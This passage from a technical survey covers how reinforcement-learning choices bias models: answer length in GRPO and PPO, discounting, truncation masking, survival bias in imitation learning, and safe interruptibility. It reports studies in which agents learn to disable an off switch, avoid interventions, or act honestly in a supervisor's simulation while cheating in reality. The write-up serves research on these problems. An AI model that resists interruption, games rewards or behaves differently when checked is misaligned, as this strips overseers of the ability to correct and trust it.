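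This may explain the apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues. Their problems were hard, so most early answers were presumably wrong, and the theorem would predict longer answers. But their value estimate rose steadily along each answer, and the bound allows this kind of error to outweigh the main term.

Fatemi and colleagues also trained a small reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer got a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as answers grew longer, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss makes answers longer. This correlation is weak evidence, because the loss includes a division by length and would fall as answers grew, whatever the cause of the growth.

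The growth in length is stronger evidence of a preference that must have come from the procedure. When every answer gets the same reward, the judgements give no reason to prefer any of them, and an exact value function would make every advantage zero. GRPO on four such problems shortened the outputs instead, soon to fewer than 80 tokens. Its advantages were all exactly zero, which left only the KL penalty, and Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers incur less of it.

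The theory predicts shorter answers on problems that a model sometimes solves. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same small model on eight MATH problems, and its average answer across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 per cent, but only because of a large gain on science questions. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on the three mathematics benchmarks. The shorter answers match the prediction, but in a separate test on AIME problems answers also became shorter under GRPO, which has no λ, so λ can't be the only cause.

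### Discounting by accident and on purpose

A low γ can change how a model reasons as well as how long it reasons. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO and λ = 1, and gave the reward for correctness its own discount factor. As they lowered it, the model switched approach more often and quickly gave up on ideas that didn't soon lead to an answer. Its scores fell as well:

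| γ for correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The three models were trained with the same questions, checker and repetition penalty, so comparing them is very close to the counterfactual test. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses about 63 per cent of its value every 100 tokens, and training left the model worse than it started on all four benchmarks. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model undervalued intermediate steps because only the tokens shortly before a correct answer got much reward.

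The evidence for impatience is weaker than the evidence for lower scores. Yeo and colleagues measured changes of approach by counting the word "alternatively", and illustrated the behaviour with an extract. In their reward scheme, a correct answer earned between 1 and 2 points and a wrong one lost up to 10, with the largest penalties for short wrong answers. Discounting shrinks later penalties as well as later rewards, so a model trained this way has an incentive to finish quickly when it expects to be right and to delay when it expects to be wrong. The behaviour might therefore look different with a reward of 1 or 0.

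Discounting helped with the repetition penalty. Repetition is a fault in particular tokens, and a discount keeps the penalty close to them. With the correctness reward undiscounted, reducing the penalty's discount factor γ from 1 to 0.999 raised the MATH-500 score from 55.7 to 58.0.

Other developers discount rewards because they want shorter answers. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. It trains with GRPO, so the discounted reward affects every token in the answer equally. In Yeo and colleagues' version, early tokens get less credit than late ones, which may be why their model became impatient rather than concise.

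The theory behind the method starts from an approximation. If a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful answers take L steps on average, its expected discounted reward for γ near 1 is about

$$p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big]$$

As γ approaches 1, any difference in p eventually outweighs the differences in L. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, once γ is above some threshold, the best policy is the most accurate one, with ties going to the policy with the shortest successful answers. The threshold depends on the policies being compared and can be very high. If one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time in 500 tokens and another 75 per cent of the time in 300, the more accurate one scores higher only when γ is above about 0.9997.

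In practice, the method shortened answers at little cost. These are some of the results, with accuracy in per cent and length in tokens:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Length, γ = 1 | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |

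The researchers tried several values of γ and, among those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy, kept the one that gave the shortest answers. The small losses are partly due to this selection, so a developer who picked γ without it could do worse. In a separate test on GSM8K, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

Discounting can have side effects even when it is deliberate. When the discount applied to the whole answer rather than only the reasoning, the model sometimes dropped formatting tags or left zeros off long numbers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They use a KL penalty to slow the change, and update the reference model regularly so that the policy can still improve.

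Keeping γ close to 1 also offers less protection in standard GRPO than it should in theory. If a group consists of two correct answers of different lengths, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the shorter one an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, however close γ is to 1.

The brevity in this work comes from the procedure, since it would disappear if the discount factor γ were 1 and the checker stayed the same. It is also intended, because the designers chose γ to produce it.

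### Answers that run out of room

Every training program also sets a maximum answer length to save memory and time. If an answer reaches the limit before stating a result, the checker has nothing to mark and the program usually gives it 0, even if the reasoning was sound. In GRPO, a zero becomes a negative advantage whenever another answer in the group is right. With three right answers out of eight, an unfinished answer gets −0.375 before dividing by the group's standard deviation, the same as a wrong answer.

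A length limit can make training favour a worse method. Suppose a short method is right half the time and always fits within the limit. A longer method is right 90 per cent of the time when it finishes, but it finishes within the limit only half the time. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the longer method scores 45 per cent, so training favours the short one. With a high enough limit, the same checker would give the longer method the higher score.

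In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40 per cent of a model's answers at the start of training. At first, accuracy improved because more answers finished within the limit. The model's accuracy on finished answers began to improve only after about 100 steps.

A length limit doesn't reliably keep answers short. When Yeo and colleagues rewarded only correctness, two models wrote longer and longer answers until many exceeded the context window of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy fell. The share of over-long answers levelled off below 100 per cent, which the researchers interpret as the limit acting as a hidden length penalty.

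One remedy is masking, which excludes unfinished answers from the update so that they are neither rewarded nor punished. *DAPO* (2025) introduced it because the default penalty, a side effect of the length limit, could punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 30 to 36. *DAPO* later added a deliberate length penalty, which is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. This raised the score from 38 to 41. The paper added its changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

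Masking introduces a bias of its own, because the model is no longer penalized for failing to finish. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, varied the share of unfinished answers that it masked. With more masking, answers lengthened faster, settled closer to the length limit and became less diverse. Masking 30 per cent of unfinished answers made answers lengthen about as fast as masking all of them. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then fell sharply. A selective mask, which covered only unfinished answers that didn't repeat themselves and met other conditions, was more stable and ended with better performance than either full masking or none.

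Whether masking truncated answers helps seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking clearly helped at about 8,000 tokens, but that at 32,000 tokens a model trained without it did better, particularly on code, and wrote shorter answers. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, also found large benefits at 8,000 tokens, and found that masking led to longer answers at 20,000. The limit probably matters because a tight one cuts off many sound answers, while answers that exceed a generous one are more often loops or rambling. *Part I* reports that at higher limits the mask mostly removes unproductive answers, and penalising those is closer to what a labeler would want.

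Masking can also leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good answers reached the limit. Masking them discarded most of the batch, and too few answers remained in each group for their rewards to differ. The advantages went to zero and learning stopped, but the cause was not visible in the loss. The solution was to raise the limit so that good long answers could finish.

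Agents, which act over many turns, face a similar choice about when to end a run, but there is much less evidence about it. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) trains models on tasks where they must gather information by asking questions, and cuts a run short when it appears to have stalled. For comparison, the researchers also ended runs at random. On one task, a 20 or 50 per cent chance of stopping at each step ended runs too early, which suppressed exploration and weakened the learning signal. At 20 per cent, only about one run in nine would get past ten steps. Because the training program stopped the runs, the experiment shows that early cut-offs can hurt learning, but not that agents learn to stop early on their own.

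## How the end of an episode is valued

An agent can learn to end an episode (one run of a task) early, or never to end it, because of the value the training code gives to whatever comes afterwards. An episode may end because the agent has finished the task, fallen over or been stopped by a person. The code usually counts everything after that as zero, so the agent gains by ending the episode if continuing would earn less than zero. This comparison with zero is part of the task when a designer writes the rewards by hand, but when a program learns them from demonstrations or comparisons, whether they are above or below zero may be arbitrary.

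### Agents that linger and agents that quit

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations instead of a labeler's judgements. A network called the discriminator estimates D, the probability that an action in a given situation came from the expert rather than the agent. One common formula for the agent's reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, so both give more reward to actions that look more like the expert's.

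When a discriminator gives every step the same reward, the sign of that reward determines whether an agent gets a higher return by prolonging the episode or by ending it early. Suppose a task needs ten steps and the discount factor is 0.99. At +1 a step, the return is about 9.6 for finishing the task and 100 for never finishing. At −1 a step, the return is about −9.6 for finishing and −1 for quitting after one step. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the tendency to linger "survival bias" and the tendency to quit "termination bias".

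A better discriminator does not necessarily help. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator identifies the backward step and gives it no reward. It gives the step from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2 and the final step a D of 2/3, which the positive formula turns into rewards of 0.69 and 1.10. After discounting, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, because the detour collects the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice. The detour earns more at any discount factor above about 0.73.

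Jena and colleagues make the same point with a discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert action and zero for any other. An agent one step from the goal gets R for finishing. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and an expert one, its discounted return is almost 50R at a discount factor of 0.99, and is higher than R at any discount factor above 0.618.

Survival bias can also look like successful imitation. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. It still scored about 1,000 points, a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the demonstrated actions directly. The same bias made a simulated robot arm fail completely at reaching a block in as few frames as possible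 when it was trained with the positive formula and 600 human demonstrations.

### Learning what the end is worth

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixes this by adding an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator sees both the expert and the agent in this state and learns a reward for it, as it does for any other state. In the ten-step example, the absorbing state would also give a reward of +1 per step. Finishing would then be worth 9.6 from the task plus 90.4 from the absorbing state, for a total of 100, the same as never finishing. Episode length no longer affects the total reward, so the agent can increase it only by behaving more like the expert. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

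*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) compared results with and without the absorbing state. Without it, the positive formula did much better than the others on tasks whose episodes vary in length, but adding it removed the difference. The paper infers that much of the learning had come from reward bias more than from imitation. This is close to a clean counterfactual test, because the absorbing state changes how the program values endings and leaves the expert's demonstrations unchanged.

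Jena and colleagues instead leave the value of the end of an episode at zero and change the reward formula to log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward. It is positive when D is above one half and negative when D is below. If the reward is R for an expert action and −R for any other, an agent that loops loses as much reward as it gains, and neither looping nor ending the episode early earns more than following the expert.

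They tested it in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or time runs out. In the other three, a wrong action can also end the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is already open. In DistShift, stepping into lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates as percentages.

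| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the end | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With D fixed at 0.5, the agent solved Empty every time without learning anything from the expert, because ending the episode there is the same as completing the task. In GoToDoor, it tended to open the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time.

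The learned reward for the end did poorly when there were wrong endings. Jena and colleagues suggest this is because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. If most of the expected reward comes from that state, the small difference between opening the right door and the wrong one has little influence. However, they tested their own version of the method, which learns only from fresh data, while the original reuses old data. Each figure comes from 60 episodes over three training runs, so the neutral reward's lead of 4 to 12 points over the negative one is much less certain than the positive one's failure.

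The neutral reward is also less neutral in practice than in the proof. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so most rewards are negative at first. Agents commonly learn to end episodes early before learning anything else.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compares eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, and its results fit this account. Scores are scaled so that matching the expert gives about 1. With PPO as the learning algorithm, the neutral reward scored about 0 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, while the positive reward scored above 1 on all three. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, whose episodes always have the same length, the positive, negative and neutral rewards did about equally well.

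In Wang and Li's tasks where episodes can end early, the agent should stay on its feet, so survival bias would help and go unnoticed. This weakens their conclusion that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine. Positive rewards alone also did not ensure good performance. The formula e^D, which gives a reward of at least 1 for every step, failed on Ant and reached only 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang and Li suspect that such large rewards for unconvincing steps damage early learning.

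### The constant that comparisons leave open

Reward models trained on human comparisons can have the same problem. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. They fitted a reward r for every step, using the Bradley-Terry model on the clips' totals:

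$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and k is the number of steps in each clip. Adding a constant c to every step's reward adds kc to both sums, and these additions cancel. Comparisons of equally long clips can therefore show how much better one step is than another, but not whether either is better than zero. The constant does not cancel when the program trains a policy on these rewards, because an episode of T steps then gains cT. A positive c favors long episodes, and a negative c favors short ones. Comparing clips of different lengths would determine c, because c would then affect the predicted preferences.

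When the clips are equally long, the labelers' comparisons don't determine c, the constant added to every reward, so it has to be set another way. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a constant standard deviation, noting that the comparisons leave the rewards' position "underdetermined". Of these two steps, only the shift can change a reward's sign.

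Suppose the comparisons show that good steps are worth 2 more than poor ones. If half the steps in the data are good, subtracting the average gives good steps +1 and poor steps −1. An agent that can only take poor steps so far would then do best to end the episode. If nine-tenths of the steps are good, good steps get +0.2 and poor ones −1.8, so such an agent has even more reason to end the episode. The labelers' opinion of the steps is the same in both cases. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) repeated this normalization every 100,000 steps over the clips collected for labeling, so the zero point could move as the collection changed.

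Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, a fall brought a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the end of the game from the agent, so that play looked like one continuous episode. They said they did this because endings reveal information about the task. A robot whose episodes stop when it falls may learn to stay upright without any human feedback. The change also makes the constant harmless, because every policy receives it for the same number of steps.

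Reward models for chatbots mostly avoid this problem because they give one score to a whole answer. Adding a constant to that score therefore changes it by the same amount whether the answer is short or long.

### Two responses to interruption

People may also need to stop an agent while it is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside for a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from outdoor work, so it may learn to stay inside, even though the designer still considers the outdoor work more important.

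Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as an override, in which the program replaces the agent's action with another, such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated overrides, it comes to behave in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Whether this happens can depend on a single term in the learning rule.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

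$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}})$$

r is the reward just received, and s′ is the next situation. Q-learning values that situation by the best action available there, whether or not the agent gets to take it. Sarsa values it by the action the agent actually carries out, even if a supervisor forced it. If people keep shutting the robot down outdoors, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the value of going out, and Q-learning does not.

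One of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs uses an example with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can earn 1 per step on a route where a supervisor may force it to take a step worth 0, or 0.9 per step by staying where nobody interrupts. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the supervisor intervenes at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, while Q-learning still prefers the route. The rewards and the supervisor's behavior are the same for both algorithms, so Sarsa's preference for avoiding interruption comes from its update target.

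Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the executed action. The theorems apply to tasks with a finite number of situations, and only if the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A supervisor who always interrupts in the same place could prevent this, so the theorems allow the probability of interruption to approach 1 only gradually. They describe the agent's behavior in the limit and do not cover how long it takes to get there. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the interrupted runs instead is likely to introduce its own bias.

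### Off switches and whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested the prediction with neural networks. In its off-switch task, the shortest path to a goal worth 50 points crosses a cell where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to use the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

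This result depended on which action the program recorded. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that each update applied to the action the interruption forced on the agent, not the one the agent had proposed. If the program records the proposed action, moving left sometimes appears to leave the agent in place, and Q-learning treats the interruption as part of the environment, like a wall.

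In another task, the agent can drink whisky on the way to the goal for an extra 5 points, after which 90 per cent of its actions are random. Rainbow drank the whisky, because its target is calculated as if the agent could still take the best action afterwards. Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky when its target was replaced with Sarsa's. It also learned this quickly when its own target included the actual rewards from three steps instead of one. The same indifference that keeps an agent from interfering with its off switch therefore also keeps it from learning that it is damaging itself.

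### Which next action the target uses

Leike and colleagues attributed these results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, evaluates the policy it is following, while an off-policy one, such as Q-learning, can learn about a different policy from the one that produced its data. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction does not predict how an algorithm responds.

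The modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule to the usual mathematical description of a task. The rule gives the probability of each executed action, given the situation and the agent's whole policy. It can represent a supervisor's override, the effect of whisky or a broken motor. Three learning objectives that lead to the same policy in an ordinary task can lead to different ones under such a rule.

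Reward maximisation compares policies by the reward they actually collect. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and moving towards those that score well, and they fully account for any modification. Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, assumes the best next action and ignores modifications completely. The third objective, policy value, takes the next action from the current policy, which is ambiguous when the executed action can differ from the policy's choice. The "virtual" version uses the policy's choice and ignores modifications. The "empirical" version uses the executed action, so it accounts for later modifications but not for how the current choice might trigger one.

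Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa both converge to the policy that would be best if there were no modifications, as long as they keep trying every action in every situation. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but Langlois and Everitt construct a task in which no solution exists. Virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, yet they have three different objectives, and virtual Sarsa learns the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the next action used in the target determines the objective.

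In the paper's main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either setting, it can complete the task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while cheating earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and, if the policy cheats in the simulation, forces the agent to abort with a penalty of 3. The agent's choice of setting is randomly reversed one time in ten. The table shows what each algorithm learned, the average reward that follows from these rules, and the results on modified versions of the off-switch and whisky tasks.

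| Algorithm | On-policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | reality | cheats | tries to cheat | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | yes | reality | cheats | tries to cheat | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | simulation | cheats | tries to cheat | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | reality | honest | cheats | 2.7 | yes | no |

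In the main experiment, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Honest work in both settings, with reality as the choice, would earn a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well in the supervisor's simulation and cheating in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms cheat in a way that is obvious to the supervisor. That preference is reasonable when someone is watching and can fix the reward, but it is a poor one for the whisky task, where the modification is harm that the agent ought to avoid.

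A designer can sometimes handle the whisky and the off switch differently. If the program records the actions the agent proposes after drinking, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid drinking. The program can still record executed actions for the off switch. This works only when the modification depends only on the situation and the agent's choices in it, so it can't be used for the supervisor's simulation.

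Policy gradient methods fit none of these categories. In another test, three levers gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a rule made each lever less likely to move the more the policy favoured it. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst lever and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa favoured the best lever and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best lever and the middle one and had the lowest average, −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work, and Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible. PPO and GRPO are also policy gradient methods, so the guarantees for Q-learning do not extend to them.

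*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the study of interruption to several agents that learn at once. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies navigation policies with memory, and calls Langlois and Everitt's model the closest formal match to its interruptions.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tests more directly how the value of an ending affects an agent's response to interruption. Its method improves an existing policy by learning from an expert's emergency stops. The training code can mark a stop as terminal, which sets all later value to zero, or as a truncation, which cuts the episode short but still counts the reward the agent could have expected afterwards. The researchers marked the stops as terminal and set the reward for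 interventions to zero, so the agent got no penalty for causing one. The policy learned to avoid interventions anyway, and its success rate collapsed. The paper attributes this to the agent losing all the rewards it could still have collected after a terminal stop, which is the same incentive that keeps an imitation agent from finishing its task.

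## Averaging the loss over the length of an answer

Once the training program has an advantage for every answer, it combines the losses from thousands of tokens into one update. GRPO averages first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. The first average divides by the answer's length, so for a given advantage, the reward or penalty on each token is weaker in a longer answer.

### Four answers of two lengths

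Suppose a model gives four answers to a question. Two are right and two are wrong, and each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 400. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. These are the weights on each token, leaving out the division by four that applies to all of them:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight without division by length |
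|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +1 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +1 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −1 |

The last column is the exact policy gradient for these advantages. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so multiplying its gradient by the advantage gives every token the full +1 or −1. Dividing by length has the same effect as changing the rewards so that the short right answer counts as four times as good as the long right one, and the short wrong answer as four times as bad as the long wrong one. Training therefore favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones, although both wrong answers still become less likely.

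These two effects can cancel, leaving the average length unchanged. This happens if the policy can adjust each answer's probability separately and all four start out equally likely, because the short right answer then gains as much probability as the short wrong one loses, and likewise for the long ones.

The effects on length don't cancel when the answers have other lengths. Suppose both right answers have 200 tokens and the wrong ones have 100 and 400. Without dividing the loss by length, training shortens the average answer, because the wrong answers are longer on average. With the division, the right answers get weights of +0.005 each, and the wrong ones get −0.01 and −0.0025. The average answer then gets longer, because most of the penalty falls on the short wrong answer. The checker's verdicts are the same in both cases. A few very short wrong answers are enough to make training lengthen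 the average answer.

Dividing by length can even make a model less accurate. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an example with three possible answers: a right answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 80 per cent, a right answer of one token with 10 per cent, and a wrong answer of 100 tokens with 10 per cent. The short right answer gets 100 times the weight of the long one. Its probability rises, but the probability of the long right answer falls by more, and the wrong answer gains the difference. Schwab studies methods that sample one answer per question, but the example has only one question, so it also describes a GRPO group without the division by spread.

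This reversal requires extreme differences in length. In Schwab's example, one right answer must be more than about 33 times as long as the other. Schwab also proves that a gap in length between right and wrong answers can't cause the reversal alone; lengths must also vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones. In another of Schwab's examples, learning with the division lost reward at first, then recovered and overtook learning without it, so a biased update does not always lead to a worse model.

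### Dr. GRPO and the length of wrong answers

Liu and colleagues derived the gradient of the expected reward, using the group's average as the baseline, and found that neither of GRPO's divisions appears in it. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length. Dividing by a constant only rescales the update.

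The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on MATH questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, and Dr. GRPO prevented most of this later growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. The researchers saw a similar difference with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra mathematical pretraining. GRPO raised its accuracy and answer length together, which could be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO kept the answers shorter.

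Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested the length division separately by keeping GRPO's division by spread and comparing averaging within each answer with averaging over all the tokens in a group. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging within each answer left wrong answers much longer than right ones. With a model that had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, training was stable with either method.

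Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much answers to the same question varied in length. Early in training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 110 per cent of the mean for the first model and 45 per cent for the second. This fits the derivation, since dividing by length doesn't affect the balance between answers of equal length.

Nohara and colleagues also tried a method that samples 16 answers and trains only on the eight shortest. This should encourage brevity, but answers got longer. The researchers suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers, so the model never received a penalty for them.

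Another experiment suggests that wrong answers are the source of the growth. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under a simpler method that raised the probability of right answers and lowered that of wrong ones. They did not when the simpler method used only right answers, but dropping the wrong answers also lowered the simpler method's accuracy from 65.9 to 53.6 per cent.

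Samineni and colleagues blame the combination of giving every token the same advantage and dividing by length. When the reward comes at the end and the baseline depends only on the question, the exact gradient also gives every token the same advantage, so only the division departs from it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and found the same trends in performance with and without the length bias, so the division probably did not cause those trends.

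A preference about length can also affect content. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) applies GRPO to images with many objects, where a longer output lists more of them. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and the paper argues that dividing the loss by output length then pushes the model towards listing fewer objects. To avoid this, it divides by a constant instead, as Dr. GRPO does.

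Liu and colleagues found the same mistake in five open-source implementations of PPO: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by answer length, which the published PPO objective does not do. The practice is older than GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it came from pretraining code. In pretraining, programs pack text into blocks of a fixed size, so taking the mean divides the loss by a constant. In reinforcement learning, taking the mean introduces a bias because answers differ in length.

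### Longer answers as a sign of reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training while its scores rose, and the longer answers contained more checking and reconsidering. Many researchers concluded that the model was learning to think for longer. Several groups reproduced the growth, some using the PPO code that Liu and colleagues later found to be biased.

To test whether self-reflection helped, Liu and colleagues took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had self-reflected at least once in eight attempts. They sampled 100 answers to each question and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate.

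The division cannot easily explain all of the growth, however. Liu and colleagues measured answers to 500 MATH questions from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model, excluding answers cut off by the length limit. Right answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, whereas the division should lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones. A model can't be sure while writing whether its answer will be right, so a habit learned from wrong answers may spread to right ones. Even so, equal growth is weak evidence that the division is the main cause. Wrong answers are probably longer partly because hard questions need more reasoning and produce more mistakes.

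Some growth in answer length also remains after the repair. Dr. GRPO's answers lengthened while its reward was rising, and the difference from GRPO appeared mainly later. Liu and colleagues show this in plots but don't quantify the share of growth that remained, which would depend on the model and how long it trains.

Other settings can reverse the trend. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the settings of *DAPO*, which averages the loss over all tokens, and made 16 updates from each batch of answers. Answers became shorter and test scores fell. When they made only one update per batch, answers kept getting longer and scores stayed stable.

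Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with length penalties of different strengths. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version scored 24.7 per cent with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000. Across most of their tests, however, a model's most common final answer was more likely to be right when its responses were longer. In that sense the extra length improved the model's reasoning, but single attempts were no more accurate because they also differed from the most common answer more often.

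### The opposite effect in GSPO

In February 2026, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argued that the division has no great effect in GRPO but matters more in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). GSPO, a 2025 method, replaces GRPO's separate probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

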